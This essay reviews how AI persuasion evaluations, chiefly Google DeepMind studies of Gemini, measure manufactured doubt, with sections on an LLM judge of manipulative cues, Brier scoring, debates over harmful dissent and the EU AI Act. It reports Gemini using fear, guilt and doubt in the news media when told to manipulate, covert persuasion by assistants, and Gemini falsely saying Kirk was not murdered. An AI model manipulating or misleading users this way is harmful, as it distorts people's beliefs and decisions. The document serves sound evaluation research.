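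That paper sorts the means of persuasion into six mechanisms: building trust and rapport, seeming human, personalising messages, deceiving, using manipulative strategies such as fearmongering, and altering how choices appear. It also separates outcome harm, which comes from what people end up believing or doing, from process harm, which comes from the manipulation itself. Manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning and so wrongs her even if it doesn't change what she believes or does.

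The tobacco companies' methods fall under different headings in this scheme. Cherry-picking appears under altering choices, and fake expertise under deception. Gaslighting, or trying to destabilise someone's sense of reality, is one of the manipulative strategies. El-Sayed and colleagues also include, among their examples of harm, an AI that convinces large numbers of people that doing nothing is their best response to climate change. But they have no separate entry for making people doubt the institutions that inform them.

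The 2026 study has one. After workshops with outside experts, Akbulut and colleagues settled on eight manipulative cues, which are types of wording that they class as manipulative. Two of them concern doubt:

- Doubt in one's environment means making a user uncertain by questioning information from the people around her, or from institutions such as the news media.
- Doubt in one's own perception means questioning the user's perspective, abilities or memory of events.

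The others are appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency.

A language model acting as a judge checked every message Gemini sent in the policy experiments. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of messages when the researchers had told Gemini to manipulate, and in 8.8% when they had given it only the goal. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and maligning an out-group. The study can therefore show how often the AI tried to sow doubt, but not how often it succeeded.

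The researchers checked whether each cue correlated with belief change. Conversations in which Gemini cast doubt on the user's environment or maligned an out-group were more likely to end in belief change. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change.

The result for the environment cue is the most interesting in the study for anyone worried about manufactured doubt, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers did not correct for running many tests. Eight cues and four outcomes give up to 32 correlations (fewer in practice, because they left out rare cues), and one or two in 32 would pass the usual 5% test by luck. They also revised these results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

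Even a firm correlation would have other explanations. A longer conversation gives the AI more chances both to use a cue and to persuade. The topic could also affect both. One of the American policies was to end federal funding for the public broadcasters NPR and PBS, and an AI arguing for that would naturally question how far people can trust the news. If people were also easier to persuade on that policy, the cue would seem to work even if it had no effect.

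The belief changes in this correlation were the flips and strengthenings described above, so it bears on whether casting doubt helps to convert people and cannot show whether it leaves them in doubt.

### The automated judge and honest caution

The count of cues depends on the judge's accuracy. The judge was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples labelled by between two and five outside experts. The researchers then built a harder set, mostly from messages that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, and had two people label each message. On this set the judge was right 57.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Both figures cover all eight cues together, so the judge may be better or worse at spotting doubt.

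The human labels on the hard set may be part of the problem. When experts reviewed a small sample, they agreed with the judge more than with the lay labellers, though not much with either. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.15 between the experts and the judge and −0.05 between the experts and the lay labellers. With agreement this low, the definitions are probably part of the problem too.

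Under the definition of doubt in one's environment, questioning other people's information counts as sowing doubt even if the questions are fair. An AI that tells a user to check a lobby group's figure against the original report arguably qualifies. By contrast, a message counts as an appeal to fear only if it exaggerates or invents a danger.

The researchers also simulated conversations, with a second language model playing the participant, and one finding from these fits this worry. In a control version, they gave Gemini no side to promote and told it to help the user reach a decision. The judge found cues in only 1.9% of these messages, compared with 64.5% when Gemini had instructions to manipulate and 22.3% when it had only the goal. But doubt in one's environment made up a larger share of the cues in the control conversations than in the persuasive ones.

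The judge may have mistaken a helpful AI's warnings about unreliable information for manipulation, or it may simply have made errors. Its accuracy, precision and recall on the clear examples imply that it wrongly flagged about 5% of those that contained no cue, so a rate of 1.9% could be entirely false alarms.

The distinction would matter to a developer who acted on the count. El-Sayed and colleagues suggest using classifiers like this one to train models to be less manipulative. A model that loses points whenever it questions a source may learn to stop warning people about unreliable ones.

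### How the results fed a release decision

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which used earlier results from the same method, states that the company's framework for severe risks focuses on outcome harms. Counting cues might be enough if release decisions depended on process harm instead. The report states that Gemini 3 Pro manipulated people more effectively than the non-AI baseline did, but not significantly more than earlier models, and that it did not reach the alert threshold. The company judged the model acceptable to release.

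When Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the framework, it described the dangerous capability as the ability to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings. An AI that lowered the confidence of everyone in a population in a vaccine from 95 to 55 would surely meet that description. But it would score zero if the company measured only flips and strengthening.

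### What an average hides

Many other researchers report how far people moved on average, which avoids the threshold problem and creates another. Suppose 90 people all start at 90 out of 100 on a true claim. In one experiment, everyone falls to 60. In another, 60 people stay at 90 and the other 30 drop to 0. The mean afterwards is 60 both times:

- If everyone falls to 60, the mean is (90 × 60) ÷ 90 = 60, and nobody has flipped.
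- If 30 people drop to 0, the mean is (60 × 90 + 30 × 0) ÷ 90 = 60, and 33% have flipped.

The average rating alone can't distinguish an AI that makes everyone somewhat unsure from one that converts a third of its audience and leaves the rest unchanged. The flip rate distinguishes them here, but it doesn't show how far people moved. If the 30 people who flipped had dropped to 49 instead of 0, the flip rate would still be 33%, but the mean would have fallen by about 14 points instead of 30. A plot of the ratings before and after would show both how many people moved and how far. The standard deviation of the final ratings would also help, since it is 0 when everyone lands on 60 and about 42 when a third land on 0 and the rest stay at 90.

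The choice of measure can change an evaluation's conclusion. Wu and colleagues varied how confident an AI sounded, and reported both whether people changed sides and how far their beliefs shifted. Highly confident answers shifted beliefs further than hesitant ones, but only the moderately confident answers led significantly more people to change sides. If the researchers had counted only people who switched, they would have concluded that sounding highly confident does not make an AI more persuasive.

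### Other evaluations from 2025 and 2026

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports three large AISI experiments that measured agreement on a percentage scale. The scale captures partial shifts in agreement, but the headline results are averages. A month after one experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained. That average could mean that everyone kept some of the change or that a minority kept all of it. The AI was instructed to persuade people of a set position, as it was in Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison with expert humans.

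A few studies measure certainty separately from belief. The clearest recent example in AI research is *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), in which people held spoken conversations with GPT-4o about how far feminism has gone. The researchers asked them what they believed and, separately, how certain they were on a scale from 0 to 10. Certainty averaged 7.8, which leaves plenty of room for a fall. However, because the topic is a matter of opinion, nobody can say whether a loss of certainty would be a harm.

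*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes four experiments that recorded whether people switched to the AI's answer and how far their confidence moved towards it. The researchers committed to both measures in advance in the first two experiments, while confidence was a secondary measure in the other two. These data would show if someone kept their answer but became less sure of it. Because the AI was right in some trials and wrong in others, the researchers can also compare how much confidence people lost after a correct argument and after a mistaken one.

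When researchers ask about trust, they nearly always mean trust in AI. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) warned some participants about the AI before it tried to change their minds, and measured participants' beliefs and their general trust in AI before and after. These measures can show whether the warning protects people but also makes them warier of AI in general. The study would need another question to show whether the AI had damaged anyone's trust in newspapers.

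*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 people, some of whom used an assistant that covertly argued for one side on universal basic income. The researchers asked about trust in the assistant and in AI generally. They coded "not sure" as the middle of a five-point scale in the weekly trust ratings from before the persuasion began, so a middle score is as ambiguous as a rating of 50.

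The small effect in the title also concerns views on basic income. After eight weeks of covert argument, people might hold the same views but be less certain of them, and an index of support would not show this.

Evaluations also need to measure action separately, because a change in attitude is a poor guide to what people will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the persuasion strategies that changed attitudes most were not reliably the ones that got people to sign a petition. Telling people about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures. Across the eight strategies in the second study, the correlation between the two effects was 0.18, though with so few strategies the researchers could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

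### Tests without human participants

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) warns that models with superhuman powers of manipulation could "erode societal epistemology", roughly a society's ability to work out what is true. Manufactured doubt has this effect. xAI tested for it only with MakeMeSay, an automated game in which one AI tries to get another to say a secret codeword within 15 turns without the other AI guessing the word. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games, down from 13% for Grok 4, and xAI concluded that its powers of persuasion posed no significant risk. But tricking a small language model into saying a word has little to do with making people unsure what to believe, so the score doesn't show whether Grok 4.20 could erode societal epistemology.

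A model's score on one test may not indicate much about how persuasive it is in general. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compared 15 models on nine automated tests, including MakeMeSay. Seven different models came first on at least one test. Across the eight tests that gave reliable scores, the average correlation between rankings was only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The rankings differed partly because some models refuse manipulative tasks, and a refusal scores zero. A low score can therefore mean that a model is unwilling to persuade, and different instructions might change that.

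In all nine tests, a model does well by producing a particular result, such as a donation, an accepted claim or a more persuasive text. The closest to a test of doubt is a debate in which the model argues for a deliberately wrong answer against two other AIs. It is scored on how far the group moves towards that answer, so it would get no credit for making the others doubt the right answer if they then switched to a third option.

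The research group FAR.AI measures whether models attempt persuasion on harmful topics at all. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that in August 2025, models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade almost every time on controversial topics and conspiracy theories. Like the count of manipulative cues, this measures what an AI attempts, not how it affects the listener.

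None of these tests gives the AI the goal of making people doubt. The flood barrier experiment by Yazan and colleagues comes closest, because the AI only argued against the experts, but that experiment had no control group.

### Reanalysing the ratings

Officials deciding whether to release a model can understand a threshold result, such as 46% of people changing sides, more easily than an average shift of 8 points. A threshold can also filter out noise, because people who answer the same question twice often differ by a few points for no reason. The rule for strengthening filters out this noise fairly well except near the ends of the scale, but the rule for flips counts someone who wavers between 51 and 49 as having changed sides.

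Using thresholds also loses no information as long as the researchers keep the ratings. Akbulut and colleagues recorded answers from 0 to 100 before and after every conversation, and they write that they aim to release their data. Anyone with the ratings could quickly plot them, count the people who lost 20 points or more without crossing 50, and see whether the AI produced more of them than the cards did. The thresholds hid little unless it did, in which case the published odds ratios understate what Gemini can do.

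A reanalysis could not supply the missing answers about certainty and trust in outside sources, or show what Gemini would have done if instructed to leave people unsure. Finding out would require running the experiment again. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, announced that Google DeepMind was releasing all the materials other teams need to do this. A new team could keep most of the design, add two or three questions before and after the conversation, and add a group that talks to an AI whose only goal is to make people doubt.

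## Deciding when doubt is a harm

If a new team runs that experiment and people leave the conversation much less sure of their beliefs, the team can't yet conclude that the AI harmed them. Some of them may have been too sure to begin with. If an evaluation counted every loss of confidence as harm, an AI that never corrected anyone would score as the safest.

An evaluator can apply three tests:

1. Did the person's credence move towards what the evidence supports, or away from it?
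2. Were the AI's statements accurate, and did it select them fairly?
3. Can the person still respond to good evidence afterwards?

### Scoring a credence

The Brier score measures how far a credence is from the truth. The evaluator writes the credence as a number between 0 and 1, subtracts the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false), and squares the result. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. An answer of 50% scores 0.25 whether the claim is true or false.

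If a claim is true, a person who gives it a 95% probability scores (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025. If her confidence falls to 60%, she scores (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16, which is much worse.

But suppose the claim is of a kind that turns out true only 60% of the time, as might be the case for promising results from small early trials. She can't know which ones will hold up, so the evaluator works out her expected score:

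- At 95%, it is 0.6 × 0.0025 + 0.4 × 0.9025, or about 0.36.
- At 60%, it is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24.

The same loss of confidence now improves her score. In general, if claims of some kind are true with frequency q and a person gives them credence p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term reflects how unpredictable the claims are, and nobody can reduce it. The second is the squared distance between the person's credence and the one the evidence supports. Doubt can therefore go too far. If the right credence is 60%, someone whose credence falls from 95% to 25% has the same expected score as before.

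Experts will rarely agree on an exact figure for q, the credence the evidence supports, but an evaluator often doesn't need one. A fall from 95% to 60% is a harm if q is above the midpoint, 77.5%, and an improvement if q is below it. For a vaccine backed by several large trials, experts who disagree about whether q is 93% or 99% will still agree that the fall was a harm.

When a test includes many false claims, a person's Brier score can improve simply because she doubts everything more. Suppose she gives 90% to ten claims, five of them true and five false. Her average score is 0.41. If an AI persuades her that nobody can know anything and she answers 50% to all ten, her score improves to 0.25, although she is no better at telling the true claims from the false ones. Evaluators need a separate measure of discernment to detect this. The Brier score also doesn't reflect a loss of certainty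 that leaves the credence unchanged.

### Accurate statements, fairly selected

An AI could lower an overconfident person's credence to the right level by inventing a study. Her Brier score would improve, but the AI would still have lied to her, and the same method would work just as well against a belief she was right to hold. An evaluator therefore has to check whether the AI's claims are true. Participants' own judgments can't replace this check. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants' sense that a partner had lied was nearly unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

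Checking whether each sentence is true can also miss misleading omissions. Suppose 12 people in a vaccine trial fainted after the vaccine and 11 fainted after an injection of salt water. An AI that mentions only the 12 has said nothing false. To catch this, the evaluator can show the AI's claims to people who know the evidence and ask whether the AI left out anything that would change a reader's mind. She can also have another group read a balanced summary. If the AI's audience is far less sure afterward than the summary's readers, the AI's choice of evidence or style of argument is probably responsible.

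Evaluators can also change the AI's instructions and see whether the doubt persists. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) did this with conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories. In its first study, 1,290 believers talked with versions of an AI that differed in one feature at a time. The AI reduced belief about as much when the researchers told it to inform people rather than persuade them, when they halved the length of its answers, and when they warned participants that it would try to change their minds. Its effect shrank substantially only when they told it to persuade without evidence or reasoning.

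If an AI instructed only to inform people raised as much doubt about a vaccine as one instructed to persuade them, that would suggest the doubt came from the facts rather than from pressure. The AI could still have selected those facts unfairly. Even the informing version in this study gave people counterarguments to their theories, and an AI could present only the case against a vaccine in a neutral tone.

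### Whether good evidence still works

Suppose a conversation with an AI lowers two women's confidence in a true claim, that a vaccine is safe, from 95% to 60%. They then read about a large new trial whose results were ten times as likely if the vaccine is safe as if it isn't. The first woman updates by the rules of probability, which moves her odds from 1.5:1 to 15:1 and her confidence to about 94%. The second now believes that companies fix all trials, so she stays at 60%. Their Brier scores were identical right after the conversation, so those scores would not show that only the second woman had suffered lasting damage.

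An evaluator can test whether the conversation changed how well people respond to evidence by showing everyone, including the control group, good evidence afterward and comparing how far each group's beliefs move. She should also show some of them weak evidence. A person who jumps to 94% confidence in a vaccine because a celebrity praised it isn't responding well to evidence, even though she ends up with the right answer.

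The tests can give conflicting results. An AI may accurately describe a rare side effect, mention how rare it is, and still frighten someone into a credence that is much too low. That outcome is bad, but training the AI to avoid it would teach it to hide side effects. A reasonable rule is to call doubt harmful when credence has moved away from the evidence and the AI also either misled the person or left her less able to learn. An AI that misleads someone into a better credence still wrongs her, which El-Sayed and colleagues call process harm, so evaluators should also report each test's result separately.

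### Conspiracy theories after two shootings

AI researchers already have an example of doubt that was probably good for people. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI could talk people out of conspiracy theories within days of a shocking event, when little evidence was available. The first experiment ran 3 to 11 days after a gunman shot at Donald Trump in July 2024, and its main results cover 472 Americans who suspected a conspiracy. The second ran 6 to 8 days after the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 and covers 1,042.

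Participants explained their suspicions, an AI summarised them in a statement, and participants rated their confidence in the statement from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned half of them to talk with Google's Gemini, which was instructed to argue them out of the theory. A quarter instead read a list of 15 facts about the event, and the remaining quarter debated with Gemini whether cats or dogs make better companions. Everyone then answered the same questions again.

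In the Trump experiment, people's belief in their own theories fell 7.0 points further after the argument than after the chat about pets, and 5.6 points further than after reading the list of facts. In the Kirk experiment, the differences were 7.5 and 6.5 points. Conspiracy beliefs averaged about 65 in the Trump experiment and 63 in the Kirk experiment at the start, so a typical participant probably still leaned towards a conspiracy afterwards. If the theory was false, someone whose belief fell from 65 to 58 improved her Brier score from about 0.42 to 0.34.

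The researchers also asked how far people trusted the official explanation. In the Kirk experiment, trust rose by 5.1 points more than after the chat about pets, though not clearly more than after the list of facts. In the Trump experiment, the rise was only 2.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 6.5, which is compatible with no change or with a rise almost as large as the fall in conspiracy belief. Costello and colleagues suggest that there was no clear official explanation to trust, since nobody knew the gunman's motive. People can evidently lose some confidence in one account of an event without clearly gaining any in the alternative, and here that was a reasonable response to the evidence.

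Gemini also argued differently in the two cases. The researchers used a language model to sort Gemini's sentences by strategy, then compared them with earlier conversations about older conspiracy theories. On the Trump shooting, Gemini used a larger share of its sentences to stress how much was still unknown (7.2 percentage points higher than in the earlier conversations) and a smaller share to argue from facts and logic (9.7 points lower). On the Kirk shooting, where more was known, its mix of strategies was similar to the one for older theories, except that it warned more about the harm conspiracy theories do. The researchers didn't vary the strategies at random, so they can't say whether stressing the unknowns caused people to change their minds.

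The study does less well on the other tests. In 34 of the Kirk conversations, Gemini wrongly told people that Kirk had not been murdered. Only seven of these involved people in the main analysis, and leaving them out barely changed the results. But belief ratings alone would not have revealed the error. One question is also hard to score. Agreement that there were "hidden or undisclosed factors" behind the Trump shooting fell by 7.6 points, but the motive was unknown, so the statement was arguably true.

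Two months after the Trump experiment, the police caught a second gunman on Trump's property. Participants who had argued with Gemini had about half the odds of believing that the truth about this incident would stay hidden from most people. After the Kirk experiment, the researchers found no clear effect on belief in theories about a later shooting at a church. Neither follow-up included a real conspiracy, so they can't show whether participants had become better judges or just less willing to suspect anyone.

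### The dispute over harmful dissent

Gemini stressed the unknowns because little was known, whereas the cigarette makers kept stressing unknowns for decades after scientists had found the answer. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether anyone can reliably tell these two kinds of doubt-raising apart. They write mainly about dissent in science, meaning objections to a widely held conclusion, but an evaluator who has to label a chatbot's arguments faces much the same problem.

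Carrier (2017), in *Agnotological Challenges*, proposes comparing what a study was able to detect with what people conclude from it. For example, some industry-funded studies of bisphenol A, an industrial chemical that resembles the hormone oestrogen, found no harm, but they used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen. Such a study can show that the chemical is safe for these rats, but its results are used to suggest that it is safe for people. Carrier calls this mismatch "false advertising". The criterion is useful because anyone can apply it by reading the study, without knowing the motives of those involved. It also covers implied conclusions, so it would apply to an AI that lists a vaccine's open questions and leaves the user to infer that the vaccine is dangerous.

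Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, ask when dissent holds back science itself. In their view it does so if four conditions all hold:

- Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
- The dissenting research violates established standards, as the choice of rats did.
- The research avoids the risk of a false alarm, which would cost producers money, by accepting a greater risk of missing a real danger to the public.
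- These two risks fall largely on different people.

They claim that any dissent meeting these conditions is harmful given how society is now organised, and leave open whether other dissent can be harmful too. They also reject motives as the test of harm, because some climate sceptics are sincere and scientists who want money or fame often make real discoveries.

Their best argument is that bad dissent wastes researchers' time and intimidates them. In 2005 a US congressman used flawed criticisms of a well-known graph of past temperatures to demand that the climate scientist Michael Mann hand over details of his funding, his computer code and his research history. Mann had to hire lawyers and put other work aside. A critic of Einstein's theory of relativity might break just as many scientific standards without troubling any physicist, because no powerful industry would lose money if Einstein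 was right. *On epistemically detrimental dissent* builds on this account but disputes the role it gives to severe consequences. It argues that the damage depends on skewed science and effective ways of spreading it.

On the other side, *The Fight Against Doubt*, by de Melo-Martín and Intemann, argues that the criteria others have proposed are inadequate. *On the Harms of Agnotological Practices and How to Address Them* (de Melo-Martín, 2023), the fullest recent statement of the case, argues that a criterion can prevent harm only if it is reliable and works before the damage is done. Criteria based on motives fail because proof of the tobacco companies' intentions came out decades too late. Criteria based on shared scientific standards fail because the standards are open to interpretation. Some readings condemn valuable research, while others allow the cases that everyone wanted to catch.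 Biddle and Leuschner's conditions include a violation of standards, so they have the same problem.

Acting on an unreliable criterion can also backfire. Scientists publicise bad research when they attack it, but if they ignore it, it spreads unchallenged. Banning it would most hurt outsiders who question common assumptions, some of whom are right. In *Who's Afraid of Dissent?*, de Melo-Martín and Intemann call targeting dissent "misguided and dangerous". The 2023 paper describes the alternative of making scientific institutions deserve trust, so that people who manufacture doubt have less to exploit.

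Leuschner defends the use of criteria in *Is it appropriate to 'target' inappropriate dissent?* The paper accepts that people may wrongly disqualify legitimate critics, but argues that somebody has to expose manufactured dissent to protect science and public debate. The philosopher Boaz Miller proposes other conditions, including that the dissenters demand a level of proof outside the accepted range. An AI would satisfy this condition if it called every vaccine unproven by a standard that no medicine could meet.

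De Melo-Martín and Intemann have the better case about regulating science, but much of it doesn't apply to an experiment. An evaluator can choose claims whose answers are well established. She wrote the AI's instructions, so she knows what it was meant to do, and she has the full transcript. Mislabeling a transcript silences nobody, though their warning applies again if a developer uses her labels to filter or train a model.

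One of their objections does apply inside an experiment. The sugar industry paid for arguably sound research on dietary fat, which still kept attention away from sugar. An AI could do the same by saying only true and fair things about fat. An evaluator who checked its statements would find nothing wrong, and she would notice the harm only if she also asked participants about sugar. She should therefore measure beliefs about the subjects an AI steers people away from, as well as those it discusses.

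De Melo-Martín also warns against treating opposition to a policy as a sign of false beliefs. In one survey, 77% of Germans considered climate change a global emergency, but only 44% fully agreed that each person is responsible and should behave in a climate-friendly way. People can accept the science and still disagree about what to do. Brier scores don't apply to policy support, and a fall in that support is not by itself evidence of harmful doubt.

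### Harmful manipulation in EU law

Regulators can't wait for philosophers to settle this. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the European Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* break the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

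- Someone puts the system on the market, puts it into service, or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that they decide differently than they otherwise would have.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

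Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* treats the causal link between technique, behaviour and harm as a fifth condition.

None of these conditions requires a changed belief. Suppose an AI uses deceptive arguments to confuse a woman about a vaccine. She still thinks it is safe but no longer feels able to decide whether to get it, and she misses her appointment. If she is reasonably likely to become seriously ill as a result, the ban could apply. The impaired ability to decide must also lead, or be likely to lead, to a different decision and to significant harm. Authorities needn't wait for that to happen, and they needn't show that anyone intended it.

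The guidelines state that the impairment can affect how people form opinions and beliefs, so doubt fits the definition fairly well. The requirement of significant harm is harder to meet. The main harms the guidelines list are physical, psychological, financial and economic, and they treat wider harm to society as something that may compound these. An AI that made people distrust all newspapers, without any of them losing money or falling ill, would probably fall outside the ban.

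Covington's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains that the distortion must go beyond "lawful persuasion" to be banned, so raising doubt honestly should be allowed. A system that occasionally gets facts wrong may also fall outside the ban, particularly if its provider has warned users and added safeguards. But the guidelines draw on EU consumer law, under which even accurate information can mislead if a company presents it in a way that distorts people's decisions. This is close to the requirement that an AI select its facts fairly.

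The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models has a broader definition, in a chapter meant for the developers of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines harmful manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, when it is aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. Unlike the ban in Article 5, this covers distorted beliefs even if nobody's behaviour changes, and a fall in credence from 95% to 55% plausibly counts as a distorted belief. The definition doesn't mention the ability to decide, so the Code would not clearly cover an AI that damaged that ability but left people's beliefs and behaviour the same.

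The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) criticises the Code's language as too abstract and asks for a list of concrete threats, such as using AI to discourage people from voting. Such a campaign could succeed without changing anyone's opinion of the candidates, by convincing some voters that they can't believe anything they hear about the election and so have no reason to take part.

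## Measuring lost confidence in a claim

Evaluators have to detect doubt before they can judge whether it is harmful, and whether they detect it depends largely on what they ask. If they asked only for a probability, they would miss the doubt of someone who still says a vaccine is 95% likely to be safe but no longer trusts that figure.

### Five ways to ask

An evaluator can ask people for a probability, a separate rating of certainty, or a range, and can let them say that they don't know. She can also have them spread tokens across bins to show how likely they find each possible answer. Ranges and tokens only work for questions about a quantity, such as how many vaccinated people avoid flu.

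| Format | Sample wording | What it detects | Burden | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | "What is the chance, from 0% to 100%, that this claim is true?" | A fall in credence, even if the person doesn't change sides | A few seconds | Some people say 50% because they have no idea |
| Certainty rating | "You said 95%. How sure are you that this is about right, from 0 to 10?" | A belief that stays the same but becomes less firm | A few seconds | People repeat their probability in another form |
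| "Don't know" follow-up | "Was that number a good estimate, or do you not really know?" | People who have given up on forming a view | A few seconds | Some people who do have a view take the easy way out |
| Range | "Out of 100 vaccinated people, what are the lowest and highest numbers who might avoid flu?" | More uncertainty around the same central estimate | Perhaps half a minute | People give ranges that are too narrow |
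| Tokens in bins | "Place 20 tokens to show how likely you find each answer." | The whole shape of a belief | A minute or more, plus practice | People pile the tokens into one or two bins, or make a tidy pattern |

The certainty question in the table repeats the person's own number because people easily confuse certainty with probability. Someone who has just said 60% may answer 6 out of 10 for certainty, thinking the researcher has asked the same thing twice.

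Certainty also has two parts, which *Unpacking attitude certainty* calls clarity, the sense of knowing what one's attitude is, and correctness, the sense that it is right. In its experiments, repeatedly expressing an attitude affected clarity, while learning how many others agreed affected correctness. The tobacco companies' claim that experts disagreed would presumably have lowered correctness. A question such as "How clear is your opinion to you?" could miss that effect.

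Anyone who presses a "don't know" button beside the slider leaves no number to compare with their earlier one. With a follow-up question like the one Bruine de Bruin and Carman used, people still give a number. An evaluator who asks this question before and after the conversation can count how many people have stopped regarding their number as an estimate.

Someone who answers 50 may also be torn. Tormala and Rucker (2025), in *Attitudes*, explain that a neutral answer on a single scale can come from a person who doesn't care or from one who cares and feels conflicted. Asking people to rate the case for and the case against separately helps distinguish the two. The difference matters in studies of delay, because people who feel conflicted are more likely to put off a decision.

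### Two people who both say 90%

Suppose a nurse and a student both say a vaccinated person has a 90% chance of avoiding flu over the winter. The nurse has tracked 20 vaccinated patients, 18 of whom stayed well, while the student has read a leaflet.

A Beta distribution can describe how the nurse's belief differs from the student's. It spreads a person's belief over every possible value of an unknown share, here the share of vaccinated people who avoid flu. Its two parameters, written in brackets, work like counts of cases for and against, though they need not be whole numbers. The nurse's belief is Beta(18, 2) and the student's is Beta(1.8, 0.2), which treats his leaflet as equivalent to evidence from two patients.

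If the two counts add up to n, the mean m is the first count divided by n. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the belief is spread, is √(m(1 − m) ÷ (n + 1)).

- For the nurse, the mean is 18 ÷ 20 = 0.9 and the standard deviation is √(0.09 ÷ 21), or about 0.07.
- For the student, the mean is 1.8 ÷ 2 = 0.9 and the standard deviation is √(0.09 ÷ 3), or about 0.17.

Now both hear about one more vaccinated person, who caught flu. This adds 1 to the count of cases against. The nurse's estimate falls to 18 ÷ 21, or 86%, and the student's falls to 1.8 ÷ 3, or 60%.

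An AI could leave the nurse with the same belief as the student without changing her answer. Suppose it convinces her that her ward's records are so unreliable that each patient should count for only a tenth of a case. Her belief goes from Beta(18, 2) to Beta(1.8, 0.2). She still says 90%, but the next bad story will lower her estimate to 60%. Attacks on the quality of studies, which the tobacco companies used heavily, could work the same way.

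The change would show up if the nurse distributed 20 tokens across ten bins. Before the conversation, she would put about 12 tokens in the 90–100% bin, 7 in the 80–90% bin and 1 in the 70–80% bin. Afterward, she would put about 15 in the top bin and scatter the rest, with one of them below 50%. She now takes seriously both the possibility that the vaccine protects nearly everyone and the possibility that it hardly works. A certainty rating would probably also show that something had changed, in a fraction of the time.

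People don't update this exactly, and a Beta distribution doesn't apply directly to a yes-or-no claim such as "This vaccine is safe". An evaluator can often turn such a claim into a quantity, such as how many in a million vaccinated people have a serious reaction. Otherwise, she can ask people about their certainty, or show them new evidence and see how far their credence moves.

### Entropy

Binary entropy converts a person's credence in a claim into a measure of her uncertainty. For a credence p, it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. It is 0 when she is completely sure either way and 1 when her credence is 50%. It is 0.29 bits at 95% and 0.97 bits at 60%, so a woman whose credence falls from 95% to 60% is almost as uncertain about the vaccine as she would be about a coin toss.

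But entropy doesn't show the direction of a change in belief. If an AI turned her against the vaccine and her credence fell to 5%, her entropy would return to its starting value of 0.29 bits. At 20% it would be 0.72 bits, lower than at 60%, even though 20% is much further from her starting point. Entropy also can't distinguish the nurse from the student, because it depends only on credence and both score 0.47.

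Entropy is still useful for counting how many people became less sure, as long as the evaluator also reports the credences. She should calculate entropy for each person before averaging. If half of a group stays at 95% and the other half drops from 95% to 5%, everyone is as sure as before, but the group's average credence is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit.

### What certainty predicts

A separate question about certainty is worth asking only if the answer predicts something that a participant's opinion alone doesn't. Research on attitude strength suggests that it does. Psychologists call an attitude strong if it lasts, resists challenge and influences what people do. Tormala and Rucker treat certainty as one of several predictors of strength, alongside others such as how much a person cares about the issue.

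*Consumer Conviction and Commitment* (2014) reviews experiments in which people's certainty changed but their attitude did not. In one, everyone argued against the same message and resisted it. Those who believed the message was strong came away more certain of their own view than those who believed it was weak. Another study found that the more certain people were about a political candidate, the more likely they were to hold a similar attitude at least ten days later. In a third, students' attitudes towards taking part in psychology experiments were a better predictor of whether they took part when they were certain of those attitudes.

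The same review suggests how an AI could cause doubt in someone it fails to persuade. A person who resists a sales pitch but notices she couldn't think of any good replies may conclude that she is wrong. The AI that Hackenburg and colleagues tested probably made claims faster than most people could answer them.

The link between certainty and behaviour is less secure. Conner and Norman (2022), in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, cite a meta-analysis in which intentions correlated with later behaviour at 0.64 when people were certain of them and at 0.41 when they were less certain. Squaring those figures shows that intentions accounted for about 41% and 17% of the differences in behaviour, respectively. However, the comparison rests on two studies. In another study they describe, certainty on its own predicted how closely people's behaviour matched their attitudes, but not after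 the researchers controlled for related measures. How important people found the issue was a more robust predictor, so an evaluator with room for one more question should probably ask about importance.

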